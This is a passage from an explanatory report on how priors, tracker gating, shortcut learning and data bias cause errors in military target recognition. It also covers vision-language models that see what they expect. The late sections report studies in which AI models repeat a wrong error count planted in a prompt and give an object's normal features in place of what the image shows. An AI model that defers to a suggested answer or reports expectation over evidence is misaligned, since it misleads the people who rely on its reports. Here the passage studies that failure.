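The list of classes can do more harm than the ratio. If it contains fighters, patrol aircraft and missiles but no airliners, the prior for "airliner" is zero, and zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Bo describes accuracy as the ability to predict whether something belongs to a list of targets that people chose beforehand. A test that includes only the listed classes would therefore not reveal the omission. People can forget the right answer too, but they can also think of it without being reprogrammed, as an officer on Vincennes did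 when he suggested that the aircraft might be commercial.

The tracking software selects which measurements reach the classifier. It predicts where an aircraft should be next and usually accepts only measurements inside a zone around that point, called a gate. Without a gate, echoes from birds, waves and other aircraft would corrupt the track. But the prediction can depend on how the system has classified the aircraft. Suppose it has classified an airliner as an attacking fighter and therefore predicts a descent of 3,000 feet a minute. After ten seconds, it predicts a height 500 feet lower and accepts readings within 600 feet of that. If the airliner is climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, it would be about 330 feet higher, or 830 feet from the predicted height. The software would discard the correct reading as an error or assign it to another track.

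This mechanism resembles scenario fulfilment more than the others do. The gate rejects readings that contradict the label, so the remaining evidence looks more consistent than the full set of readings was. Engineers know about this danger and can run several models of motion side by side, such as one for a descending fighter and one for a climbing airliner, or start a new track after a series of missed predictions. Whether a machine is vulnerable depends on whether its engineers have taken such precautions.

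Reference libraries record beliefs. The Vincennes crew associated a military code with Iranian F-14s. If a library contained the same association, the software would apply it to every contact until somebody changed the entry. Databases of fixed targets have a similar weakness. If a former barracks is now a school, a camera can confirm that a building stands at the listed coordinates, but not that it is still a barracks.

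Even a correct entry can become false when people's behaviour changes. Bo mentions targeting systems in which regularly changing one's phone number, combined with other indicators, can mark a person as a combatant. Suppose 30% of combatants and 10% of civilians do this, which gives a likelihood ratio of 3. If wartime displacement then raises the civilian figure to 30%, the ratio falls to 1. Software that still uses the old ratio will wrongly triple the odds that a civilian who changes numbers is a combatant.

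Finally, people set the rules for acting on a result. *Targeting people* (2019), a paper by Article 36, an organisation that campaigns on weapons, describes how algorithms classify sensor data using target profiles that people encoded in advance. A profile could include the 1988 order to presume that aircraft from Iran were hostile, and software would carry out that order without stress or exception.

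One of these rules can also bring back the anchoring that Heller describes in Patriot operators. A program that multiplies likelihood ratios gets the same result whatever order the evidence arrives in, which is an advantage over the operators. But it loses some of this advantage if it fixes a label as soon as the label's probability passes 90%. If a contact starts at even odds and gives five independent signs, two favoring "fighter" by 4 to 1 and three favoring "airliner" by 4 to 1, the probability of "fighter" given all five is 20%. If the two fighter signs come first, however, the odds of "fighter" reach 16 to 1, or 94%, and the program fixes that label before the other three arrive. If the airliner signs come first, it fixes "airliner" after two of them.

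### How far the same evidence moves a belief

The effect of a strong prior is easiest to see when nothing else has gone wrong. A contact starts with odds of 9 to 1 that it is a fighter, which is a probability of 90%. The system then receives three signs that the aircraft is climbing. Each is four times as probable from an airliner as from an attacking fighter, and the three are independent. Each sign therefore divides the odds by 4:

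9 × (1/4) × (1/4) × (1/4) = 9/64

The probability of "fighter" falls to about 12%. If the odds of "fighter" start at 999 to 1, the same signs reduce them to 999 to 64, a probability of about 94%.

| Signs of climbing received | "Fighter", starting at 9 to 1 | "Fighter", starting at 999 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 69% | 99.6% |
| 2 | 36% | 98% |
| 3 | 12% | 94% |
| 5 | 1% | 49% |

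Both calculations give the evidence its full weight. If 999 out of 1,000 such contacts were fighters, 94% would be the right answer. But that prior would be hard to defend for an aircraft leaving an airfield that airlines also use. Someone who saw only the output might conclude that the program had failed to account for the climb, when the error was in the prior.

Whether the system fires then depends on its threshold. After three signs, a system set to fire at 90% would fire on the second contact, but one set to fire at 99% would not. Being able to wait therefore gives Arkin's robot limited protection against an exaggerated prior. With starting odds of 99,999 to 1, the same three signs would leave the probability of "fighter" at 99.9%.

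Such a figure can arise without anyone choosing it. Suppose software tracks a car and treats each stop as weak evidence of a bomb plot, with a likelihood ratio of 1.2. If the driver makes 30 stops for one innocent reason, such as his job, they amount to little more than one piece of evidence. A program that counts them as independent multiplies the odds by 1.2 thirty times, which raises even odds to 237 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. The analysts in Kabul made a similar error, and this program would make it every time it met such a pattern.

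The signs of climbing also need to be independent. Three readings from one faulty altimeter provide little more evidence than one. Starting from odds of 9 to 1 in favor of "fighter", a single reading would leave its probability at about 69%, but the program reported 12% because it counted all three as independent.

In the earlier example, the odds that the contact was a fighter started at 9 to 1. If the tracker drops two of the three signs of climbing as outliers, the probability of "fighter" falls only to 69%. If it drops all three, the probability stays at 90% however long the aircraft climbs, as long as the gate keeps excluding the readings.

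A Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, lost valid measurements for a different reason in February 1991. Its software predicted where an incoming missile should appear and searched only that part of the radar's range. A small rounding error in its timekeeping grew the longer the system ran. The General Accounting Office, the investigative arm of Congress, reported in 1992 that after about 100 hours the search zone had shifted by nearly 700 metres. The battery did not engage an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. No prior belief about the missile's class caused this failure, but the system could not correct its prediction with measurements from outside the search zone.

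Readings from the wrong aircraft cause larger errors than missing readings. Suppose all three readings come from another aircraft, which is descending, and each favors "fighter" by 4:1. The odds of "fighter" rise from 9:1 to 576:1, a probability of 99.8%. If only one of the three readings is wrong, the probability of "fighter" ends at 69%, instead of the 12% that three correct readings would give. A better classifier would not help in either case, because its input would mix data from two aircraft.

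The original odds may come from a measurement on the wrong track. For example, a military code might raise the odds that a contact is a fighter from even to 9 to 1, then turn out to have come from an aircraft on the ground. Without the code, the three signs of climbing would put the probability of "fighter" below 2%. A program that has kept every piece of evidence can remove the code and recalculate. If it has stored only its latest odds, it cannot remove the code's effect because it has no record of how much the code contributed. The label on Vincennes similarly remained after the reason for it had gone.

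### What a machine lacks

Arkin and Heller's point about fatigue is well supported. Heller cites a study in which 49 minutes of a demanding mental task made soldiers 16% more likely to shoot at a target by mistake. In another, 59% of severely sleep-deprived Norwegian cadets were willing to obey an order to shoot at people who could not be positively identified as combatants. Programs don't get tired, although the Dhahran battery shows that hours of operation can matter for other reasons.

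Ordinary classification software has no reputation to protect or friend to avenge, so it lacks the motives that sometimes lead people to neglect evidence they would rather not believe. It can also check every console at once, which the crew of Vincennes did not do.

It is harder to say how many mistakes this would prevent. In the threat experiment described earlier, the prospect of a shock had no detectable effect on the criterion. The Kabul analysts were not short of time, and the false report in Taylor's police simulation would also tend to mislead a machine that had no fear but relied on the report. Fear may have contributed more on the Vincennes, but without it the false military code and the standing order would have remained.

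Using the same machine on every ship also removes the variety of judgement that separate crews provide. The crew of Sides, for example, had the same label as the crew of Vincennes but did not act on it. Two ships with identical recognisers, settings and data would reach the same conclusion, so the second would offer no check on the first. A wrong prior in a widely used program can cause the same mistake across a whole fleet.

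Engineers can also correct a prior in every copy of a program. By comparison, Heller reports that training people in statistical reasoning has had some success with simple tasks, but that researchers have not typically tested it fully in complex settings. Engineers can also replay a recorded contact with different starting odds and find the odds at which the label changes, which Fogarty could not do with the crew of Vincennes. These techniques work for assumptions that somebody wrote down as a number or a rule. A trained classifier also contains associations that nobody wrote down, which can be spread over millions of internal values, and its developers may not know about them.

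## What do classifiers learn besides the target?

Classifiers tested on MSTAR, an American set of radar images, identify the vehicle correctly about 99% of the time. One network was still right 73% of the time after a researcher had blacked out the vehicle in every training and test image. The ground around the vehicles differs slightly from class to class, and a classifier can use that difference, which is an example of shortcut learning. The usual test score doesn't reveal this, so researchers have to look for it by experiment.

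### Why the grass gives the vehicle away

Sandia National Laboratory collected the MSTAR radar images in the 1990s. The subset most researchers use contains ten vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks, several armoured carriers, a lorry and a bulldozer. Each image is 128 pixels square with the vehicle at its centre. In the standard test, developers train a classifier on 3,671 images taken with the radar angled down at 17 degrees and test it on 3,203 images taken at 15 degrees. Both sets show the same vehicles on the same type of ground.

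Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, explain how the ground can reveal the class. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the vegetation's height, density and moisture affect how strongly it reflects the radar signal. They measured the ratio of each vehicle's average brightness to that of the ground clutter around it, in decibels. At 14 decibels the vehicle is about five times as bright as the ground, and at 11 decibels about three and a half times. The ratio differs between classes, and the pattern is nearly the same in the training and test images.

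During training, a classifier can therefore reduce its error just as well by relying on the grass as by relying on the vehicle. The standard test can't show which one it relies on, because the same grass appears in the test images.

### Covering parts of the image

Researchers have known about the problem for more than twenty years. *ATR of battlefield targets by SAR* (Schumacher and Rosenbach, 2004) compared results on MSTAR with results on images from the British company QinetiQ. According to *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026), the 2004 paper and a 2005 paper by Schumacher and Schiller found that several recognition methods scored well by using clutter shared by the training and test images. Both papers warned against expecting such scores in real conditions.

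Later researchers covered parts of the images to see what the classifiers relied on. Heiligers and Huizing (2018) highlighted the pixels that most influenced a network with 97.6% accuracy and found that it relied on clutter for six of the ten vehicles. F. Zhou et al. (2018) trained a network on clutter alone. Its accuracy was over 40%, compared with 10% for guessing.

Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017), in *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, cited a problem with MSTAR as a reason for building another dataset. When the same team later removed the background clutter from a classifier's test images, its accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, almost as low as the 27% it scored when they covered the vehicle instead.

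A vehicle contains enough information to be recognised without its surroundings. When Heiligers and Huizing gave a network only the vehicle, it scored 97.2%. The classifier that fell to 33% had trained on full images, so a vehicle surrounded by blank pixels was unlike anything it had processed before. A classifier trained on full images doesn't necessarily rely on the information in the vehicle itself.

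Li and colleagues used the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members, to express each region's contribution as a single number. Suppose a network's score for the right class is 6 when it receives only the vehicle, 4 when it receives only the clutter, 8 when it receives both and 0 when it receives neither. The clutter adds 4 points if it is added first and 2 if it is added after the vehicle. Its Shapley value is the average of the two, 3 points, and the vehicle gets the other 5 of the 8.

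They made this calculation for the vehicle, its radar shadow and the clutter in eight networks, which scored between 93% and 98% on the standard test. The clutter's share ranged from 27% to 50% and exceeded the vehicle's in four networks. The network with the largest clutter share also had the highest test score. The exact shares depend partly on what the researchers used to replace a covered region, but clutter contributed substantially in every network.

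They also tested one of the causes by randomly adjusting the clutter's brightness so that the ratio no longer indicated the class. The clutter's contribution fell, but the larger networks still used its texture (the arrangement of its bright and dark points) as a shortcut.

Some classifiers may depend less on the ground around the vehicle. Scharf, Trenti and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*, classified vehicles with a tensor network, a mathematical structure from quantum physics that can be used in place of a neural network. Its accuracy was 99.05% on eight of the MSTAR vehicles. They computed each pixel's importance from the model itself and found it much higher where the vehicle stood than around it.

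They then added a faint background pattern, different for each class, and trained the model again. Accuracy was 99.86% on images with the patterns but 82.18% on the original images, so this type of model also takes a shortcut if the cue is strong enough. The evidence that the original model relied on the vehicle is weaker than a masking test would provide, because the researchers inferred it from the importance measure. They also split the images randomly between training and testing. Shaya warns that images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are almost duplicates, so a random split can put near-copies of training images in the test set. Several of the researchers work for companies, including the sensor maker Hensoldt.

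### Does a newer data set remove the shortcut?

ATRNet-STAR is a Chinese data set much larger than MSTAR. It covers 40 civilian vehicles, from cars to lorries, at four viewing angles and in five scenes, whereas MSTAR has a single grass field. Shaya used 97,375 ATRNet-STAR images to test whether greater variety had removed the shortcut.

He trained and tested a network called ConvNeXt-Small, which had first learned from ordinary photographs, on differently masked versions of the images. For the background-only version he set a square around the vehicle to zero. For the target-only version he set everything outside a square to zero. Vehicles in ATRNet-STAR are not always centred, so the position of the square might itself indicate the class. He checked this with a version that contained only the shape of the mask and no radar image. The table gives the average accuracy over three training runs:

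| Input | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, familiar scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Target only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Mask position only | not needed | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the background-only images were frames 16 pixels wide. Accuracy was almost the same when Shaya covered a smaller square, so the information comes from throughout the clutter, not only from the vehicle's edges. On ATRNet-STAR, the background alone gave 63.3% accuracy, about 25 times chance, while the position of the mask gave very little. The official training-test split of the familiar-scene images was also random, so near-duplicates may have raised the scores in that column. Even so, collecting images in several scenes had not removed the shortcut.

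The score is 73.3% without the vehicle and 98.5% with the vehicle alone. These figures overlap, so they can't be added, and subtracting the first from 100% doesn't give the vehicle's contribution. A background-only score measures what a network can learn from the background when it has nothing else to use, but it doesn't prove that a network trained on full images uses the same cue.

The test on new scenes provides better evidence of that. Here the network trained on vehicles standing on sandstone and bare soil, and Shaya tested it on images from a factory, an urban area and woodland. With the full image, accuracy was 96.8% on further images from the training scenes and 22.8% on images from the new ones. Removing the background raised accuracy in all three new scenes, to 30.8% overall, so the background had helped in the training scenes but caused errors in the new ones.

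However, removing the background recovered only 8 of the 74 points the network had lost. Even with target-only images, accuracy fell from 94.7% to 30.8%, so the clutter outside the square can't be the main cause. Some of the loss may come from clutter inside the square, which was 80 pixels wide. The box around a typical vehicle measured 45 by 45 pixels and would fill less than a third of it. The training images were also limited, because 29 of the 40 vehicles appeared on only one kind of ground.

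Shaya then repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a foundation model for radar images, which means that it was trained on a large general collection and can then be adapted to a task. Its developers trained it on about 180,000 radar images by hiding parts of them for it to fill in, so one might expect it to represent vehicles better than a network first trained on photographs. With full images, the two networks were about equally accurate on MSTAR and on the familiar scenes of ATRNet-STAR. With the vehicle removed, SARATR-X was more accurate, at 79.2% against 73.3% on MSTAR and 67.5% against 63.3% on ATRNet-STAR.

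In the new scenes, SARATR-X reached 16.8% with the full image and 26.1% with the target alone. Shaya suggests that filling in hidden patches teaches a model a lot about terrain, but he didn't test this explanation. His results don't establish which network is better in new scenes, because the official results for the data set put SARATR-X ahead of ConvNeXt.

Shaya's paper is a preprint by a single author, and most of its results come from one network. Li and colleagues found their largest clutter share in a smaller network of the same family, so other networks may rely on clutter less. But a small network that Shaya trained from scratch reached 61.8% on the MSTAR frames, and the MSTAR result agrees with two decades of earlier work. The findings on ATRNet-STAR and SARATR-X are newer and need independent confirmation. Shaya has published his code, so others can check them. ATRNet-STAR contains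 only civilian vehicles, so its percentages don't predict how well a recogniser would distinguish tanks from launchers.

### When the viewing angle becomes a cue

A radar's depression angle, the angle at which it points down at the ground, affects both a vehicle's echoes and its shadow. Shaya trained networks on some of ATRNet-STAR's four depression angles and tested them on the others, always with 230 images per vehicle. Average accuracy fell from 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away to 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees.

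Individual results varied widely around the averages. A network trained at 30 degrees scored 71% at 45 degrees, but one trained at 45 degrees scored only 42% at 60 degrees. Spreading the same number of images over more angles didn't help, and it sometimes reduced accuracy because fewer images came from the most useful angle. Shaya didn't test whether a larger collection with many images at every angle would improve accuracy.

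This distribution shift becomes a shortcut when the set of reference images, or library, is incomplete. Armed forces may have images of their own vehicles from every angle but of foreign vehicles from only a few. Shaya imitated this by giving the network images of 30 vehicles at two angles and of another 10 at only one. He then tested the network on all 40 at the angle missing for the 10, and repeated the experiment until every vehicle had been in the group of 10.

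| Angle available for every vehicle, then test angle | Accuracy on a vehicle when none has images at the test angle | Accuracy on the 10 when the other 30 have such images | Images of the 10 that received the name of one of the 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30°, then 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% | 26.4% |
| 15°, then 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% | 68.7% |
| 15°, then 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% | 89.5% |

The network became worse at recognising the 10 vehicles when half of the training images of the other 30 were taken at the test angle of 60 degrees, although the number of images per vehicle stayed the same. Shaya suggests that the network had learned to use the appearance of the angle as a cue. Every training image taken at 60 degrees showed one of the 30, so the network was likely to label an image that looked as if it came from that angle as one of them. It did so for 89.5% of the test images, compared with the 75%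 expected from random guessing among the 40 vehicles.

The network recognised 69% of the images of the 30 vehicles at 60 degrees, so a user who mostly saw such images would have little reason to suspect a gap. If the library contained a missile launcher at 60 degrees but a type of lorry only at 15 degrees, a steep view of the lorry might produce the label "launcher". Shaya calls such answers confident, but his results give the class the network chose without its score, so they don't show how confident it was.

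### Separating the vehicle from the clutter

If the ground misleads a classifier, developers can try to remove it from the images before training. Heiligers and Huizing did this with masks that follow the vehicle's outline. But someone has to draw the masks, and they are rarely available for radar images. A tight mask can also discard useful information, such as the vehicle's shadow, which lies outside the outline. A network that received only the shadow scored 77.0%.

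Other developers keep the clutter but break its link with the class. Geng and colleagues (2023) found that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60% when they swapped the clutter in the test images, so they pasted different clutter around the vehicles during training. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (Dong, Han and colleagues, 2023) reports that accuracy fell as the images included more background, and adds a training term to reduce the background's influence. It reports a significant improvement on MSTAR, but every scene in that dataset is grassland, so the method may not work in other settings, such as a factory yard.

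Jang, Cho and Kim (2025), in *Learning Object-Centric Representations in SAR Images with Multi-Level Feature Fusion*, separated vehicles from clutter without using masks for training. Their software, SlotSAR, represents the target separately from everything else in the image. It combines general features from SARATR-X with finer details of the radar echoes, because the general features alone cannot always distinguish vehicles from clutter with similar brightness and patterns.

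Across 40 vehicles, the region that SlotSAR assigned to the vehicle overlapped the correct region by an average of 36.8%, compared with 32.2% for the best earlier method tested. Overlap here is the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. For two regions of the same size, 36.8% means that they share a little over half of their area, so the separation is only partial. The test measured how well the outlines matched, so it doesn't show that a classifier using SlotSAR would recognise more vehicles in new scenes.

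Removing all context would sometimes be a mistake. An object in the middle of a lake is more likely to be a boat than a lorry, and a recogniser that uses this has a sound prior. But the link between a patch of grass and a T-72 holds only in the images from that collection, and a classifier trained on those images alone cannot tell a sound prior from an accident of data collection.

### Did a tank detector learn the weather?

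According to a well-known story about shortcut learning, the US Army trained a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. All the original pictures with tanks came from cloudy days and all those without tanks came from sunny days, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It passed its first test but failed on new photographs.

The tank experiment very probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects dozens of versions of the story, traced none of them to a report of the experiment. The versions disagree about the decade, the type of tank, whether the tanks were photographed in sunshine or under cloud, and how the researchers discovered the mistake. An influential early version appeared in a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, two critics of artificial intelligence. *Detecting Tanks* notes that they called it a "legend" and gave no source.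 Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that year without the word "legend".

The story may have grown out of a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In 2013 he recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, at which a speaker described a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin suggested from the audience that the network had merely learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He didn't say that anyone had ever confirmed this.

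The essay identifies the research as probably Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall's work on recognising tanks in aerial photographs at Philco-Ford in the early 1960s. Their method included a step that removes overall brightness, so it may not have been able to make the mistake. Kanal later wrote that the method worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Because of that secrecy, we can't rule out every version of the story, but nobody has produced evidence for one.

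Real examples also change when people retell them. Li and colleagues compare the MSTAR shortcut to a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow behind them. But its developers had trained it badly on purpose, to find out whether people would notice.

The essay also argues that biased data sets seldom ruin modern networks in practice, because developers usually start with a network already trained on a large, varied collection of photographs and randomly alter the training images so that brightness is a poor guide. The radar experiments weaken this argument. Shaya's network had trained on photographs first, and he adjusted the contrast of each image and shifted it at random, yet the clutter still revealed the class. The essay adds that accuracy on unfamiliar data seldom falls to chance. That was true in the new scenes, where the network's 22.8% accuracy was nine times chance,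 but it still misidentified more than three in four vehicles.

### Errors that fall unevenly on people

A classifier that assesses people can also rely on shortcuts, such as clothing or location. The resulting errors may affect some groups more than others. Blanchard and Bruun divide the sources of such bias into society, the system's development, and its use.

Social bias enters a classifier mainly through its training data. Some groups may be missing from the data, but records can mislead even when they include every group. Suppose two districts are the same size and each contains 20 fighters, but an army watches the first three times as closely as the second. Its records might list 15 fighters from the first district and 5 from the second. A classifier trained on these records would treat people from the first district as three times as likely to be fighters. If the army then moved more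 of its surveillance there, its next records would be even more uneven. Deleting details such as ethnicity from the data may not help, because a classifier can use other details that are correlated with them.

Bias can enter during development through the labels. In *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition with Noisy Labels*, Fu, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue that some wrong labels are unavoidable in radar data, because labelling takes expert knowledge, and that networks learn the mistakes. When the targets are people, the mistakes may all be in the same direction. Suppose analysts assume that all 100 young men in a village are combatants, when only 20 are. A classifier that reproduces their labels would score 100% in a test that uses the same labels, but be wrong about 80 men. Blanchard and Bruun warn in particular about using age, gender or race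 as a stand-in for combatant status.

Bias in use includes distribution shift, for example when an army in a city uses a tool that learned to recognise threats in the countryside. Developers may also have overlooked local customs or residents' physical disabilities. A system that continues to learn from its operators' reactions can acquire one operator's prejudices.

Much of this reasoning is inference. Blanchard and Bruun call the humanitarian consequences of bias in military AI relatively underexplored, and they give no measured error rates for a military recogniser. Their strongest examples are civilian, such as a 2018 study in which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that classifies people as male or female from photographs of their faces. The products misclassified up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

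That result shows that errors can differ greatly by skin colour and sex, but it doesn't measure how much they differ in weapon systems. A drone's camera may record a whole person from above in a few dozen pixels, without a usable face. An infrared camera doesn't record visible colour. The size of any difference, and even which group it affects, could change with the sensor and the task.

Blanchard and Bruun argue that gaps in training data can lead to bias against disabled people. If the training images include nobody in a wheelchair, the software may fail to identify a person in one and leave that person out of an estimate of civilian harm. Similarly, an estimate based on the male body may be wrong for people with other bodies. Both mechanisms are plausible, but Blanchard and Bruun give no measurements for either example.

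Shortcut learning implies that a classifier may treat a garment as evidence of a weapon if most of the armed men in its training images wear it. People make a related error. The cadets described earlier mistook tools for guns more often after seeing a man in traditional Middle Eastern clothing, though their results don't show how often software would make such an error.

Recognizing children depends on their size as well as on the training data. Johnson's method counts the detail that a sensor resolves across a person's width, so a child half as wide as an adult must be half as far away to provide the same detail. At longer range, both software and human observers have less evidence about the child, and better training data would not restore detail that the sensor never recorded.

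An average can hide all of these differences. Suppose a recogniser raises a false alarm on 4% of 950 civilians who are well represented in its training data and on 40% of 50 who are not. That makes 38 false alarms in the larger group and 20 in the smaller one, or 5.8% overall. The overall rate does not show that the smaller group faces ten times the risk.

Outsiders can rarely check for such gaps, because public military data are scarce. MSTAR and ATRNet-STAR contain vehicles and no people. *Military Ground Targets Database (MGTD) for SAR ATR* (Balleri, Aouf and colleagues, 2019) describes radar images of model military vehicles meant to allow fair comparisons between recognisers, but the files are under permanent embargo and researchers have to ask for access. Even a developer with access to military images may have few of a particular group. If a recogniser made no mistakes on 20 images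 of people in wheelchairs, its true error rate for them could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

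## Do vision-language models see what they expect to see?

A vision-language model is a general AI model that answers questions about pictures. Its developers train it on large amounts of text and images, so it can often name a vehicle that nobody specifically trained it to recognise. It also learns what familiar objects normally look like. When researchers show such models an altered object, such as a dog with five legs, they often describe the normal version.

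### How a picture reaches the language model

In a common design, developers train an image encoder and a language model separately, then join them. The encoder divides the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A small connecting network, called the projection, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the picture and the question together and writes the answer piece by piece, each time calculating how probable every possible next word is.

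The language model has already learned from text that dogs have four legs, so "four" is a probable answer to a question about a dog's legs whatever the picture shows. Most training pictures match the text, so training on them seldom corrects this association. Some developers instead train a single network on text and images from the start, but it can learn the same associations.

### Counting the legs of a five-legged dog

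In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested whether such knowledge overrides what a picture shows. In the test images, they added a leg to animals and altered logos, flags, chess positions and game boards. They also used optical illusions, and grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?", so that the wording would not suggest a wrong answer.

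Five leading models of early 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, answered every question about the unaltered objects correctly. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17%, and 76% of their answers matched the normal object. Average accuracy was 11% without the illusions, where guessing gives 50%, and 2% for animals with an extra leg.

The task was much easier for people. Volunteers who saw an altered animal for two seconds counted its legs correctly 94% of the time. Those who saw it for a fifth of a second were right only half the time, and about a third of their answers gave the animal's normal number of legs, the same kind of error the models made.

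Removing the background raised the models' average accuracy from 17% to 38%, which suggests that familiar surroundings help trigger the usual answer. But outside knowledge can't explain the errors on the grids, which the researchers had invented. The models correctly counted the marks in the cell that broke the pattern 22% of the time, and more than half of their wrong answers fitted the surrounding cells. A model might make a similar error about one unusual vehicle in a row of identical ones, though the experiment didn't test this.

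To find out where the information was lost, Vo and colleagues examined a small model, LLaVA-OneVision. At each of three stages, they trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside the model to tell four-legged from five-legged mammals. They did the same with pictures of four or five plain rectangles, which have no familiar count.

| Source of the answer | Animals | Rectangles |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier reading the image encoder | 95.3% | 99.4% |
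| Classifier reading the projection | 91.2% | 98.4% |
| Classifier reading the language model's last layer | 89.1% | 100% |
| The model's own answer | 49.7% | 65.5% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

The model answered "four" for 99% of the five-legged animals, although most of the information about the fifth leg had reached its last layer. Vo and colleagues conclude that the language model overrides the visual evidence with memorised knowledge. The comparison somewhat favours the simple classifier, because they had trained it on 5,598 images for this one distinction. The poor result on rectangles also shows that the model counted badly even when it had no familiar answer to repeat.

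### Have newer models improved?

Vo and colleagues later tested GPT-5, which reached 31% on the altered images. It scored 85% on chess pieces but only 5% on animals.

In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of images. Each pair showed a normal object and a copy with parts added or removed, such as a car with six wheels. The researchers kept most counts small, because models count large numbers badly, and offered four possible answers. Average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal images and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but these scores are based on the majority answer of 25 viewers, which hides individual mistakes.

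The models gave the normal number for 39% of the altered images and another wrong number for 11%. If they were simply bad at counting, their errors would have been spread more evenly. They also overlooked missing parts more often than extra ones, giving the normal number for 64–67% of images with a part removed and 22–36% of images with a part added.

A model's report that an object looks normal is therefore weak evidence that it is. On these averages, the models gave the normal number for 92% of normal objects and 39% of altered ones, so that answer is about 2.3 times as likely for a normal object as for an altered one. This ratio falls to about 1.4 if the possible alteration is a missing part. For the majority answer of 25 people, it is about 40 or more.

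The increase from 17% in the first experiment to 49.5% in the second doesn't measure progress, because the experiments used different images and questions. The results for model size also differed. Among the freely available models that Vo and colleagues tested, larger ones gave the normal answer more often, whereas Alzahrani and colleagues found that larger models usually did better.

AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that ranks AI models, lists a much higher score of 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro on the test by Vo and colleagues. The site doesn't describe how the score was obtained, so it needs confirmation. The test images have also been public since 2025, and a model trained on them could score well but still have the general fault.

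Instructions have helped only a little. Vo and colleagues gained 1.9 percentage points by telling models to answer only from the image and 2.7 by asking them to check their answer. Alzahrani and colleagues raised accuracy by 4.3 points by warning models that some images were altered. Letting four of the models reason at length before answering added 3.8 points.

Making a model locate each part worked better if its developers had trained it to do so. Molmo-72B, which was trained to mark objects with points, counted the altered animals' legs correctly 90% of the time when it did so, compared with 49% overall. Ordinary models gained less than one percentage point when Vo and colleagues told them to locate each leg before counting.

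### When the words mislead

A user's prompt can also create a wrong expectation. In *Seeing What Is Actually There*, Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026) reminded models of what is usually true before asking about an altered image. Some of the images were brain scans in which the researchers had replaced the tumour area with the same area from another type of scan. GPT-5's accuracy was 78% on original images and 47% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's was 71% and 47%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the drop came from the reminder, because the images changed as well. Showing an enlarged view of the relevant area helped both models, but it helped several freely available models little or not at all.

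When Vo and colleagues added only the subject's name, such as "Adidas", above each altered image, average accuracy fell from 17.1% to 12.6%. Accuracy also fell when the question named the subject. Alzahrani and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no change when they replaced a name such as "parrot" with "animal" in the question, so the effect of a name seems to depend on the test. Names could matter on military displays, where software often draws labels over the image. If one program labeled a lorry "launcher", a vision-language model reading the same screen might be more likely to repeat the label.

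Several studies have tested text-based language models for anchoring, the influence of early information that Heller described in Patriot operators. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) measured how a number in the prompt changed the probabilities that six models gave to possible answers. The answers mostly moved towards the number, but the size of the effect varied widely. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports that reasoning before answering reduced anchoring more than any other remedy tested, but that no remedy removed it.

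In *Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026), models reported how many errors they found, and some prompts contained a wrong number. When that number was too high, the GPT and Claude models repeated it exactly in 93–100% of their answers, and the Gemini models never did. GPT-4o's average count was 3.7 higher with the high number than with the low one, while Gemini 2.5's was 0.2 higher. The Gemini models reported too few errors whatever the prompt contained, so not repeating the high number didn't make them more accurate.

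Framing is the effect of wording on a judgement when the facts stay the same. For example, the Molmo models answered questions about pictures correctly 29% of the time when the question began "How many" and 45% when it began "Count", apparently because "Count" more often triggered their pointing ability. The five leading models in the first experiment gained only about one point from the same change.

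The evidence on confirmation bias is less direct. Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini a correctly labeled picture of a five-legged animal before asking about another. Its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 1.8%, and its written reasoning sometimes included doubts about the label. GPT-4.1 improved from 10% to 25%. Doubting evidence that contradicts an expectation resembles confirmation bias, but two models on one task are a small sample. The experiment also doesn't test the mistake made in Kabul, where analysts interpreted a long series of new observations to fit an early suspicion.

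### Tests on military vehicles

Almost all of this evidence comes from text, familiar objects and computer-made images. Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), a team that included US Army Research Laboratory researchers, tested models on military vehicles in *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*. An ordinary detector first found each vehicle and cropped it from the image, and a vision-language model then named it.

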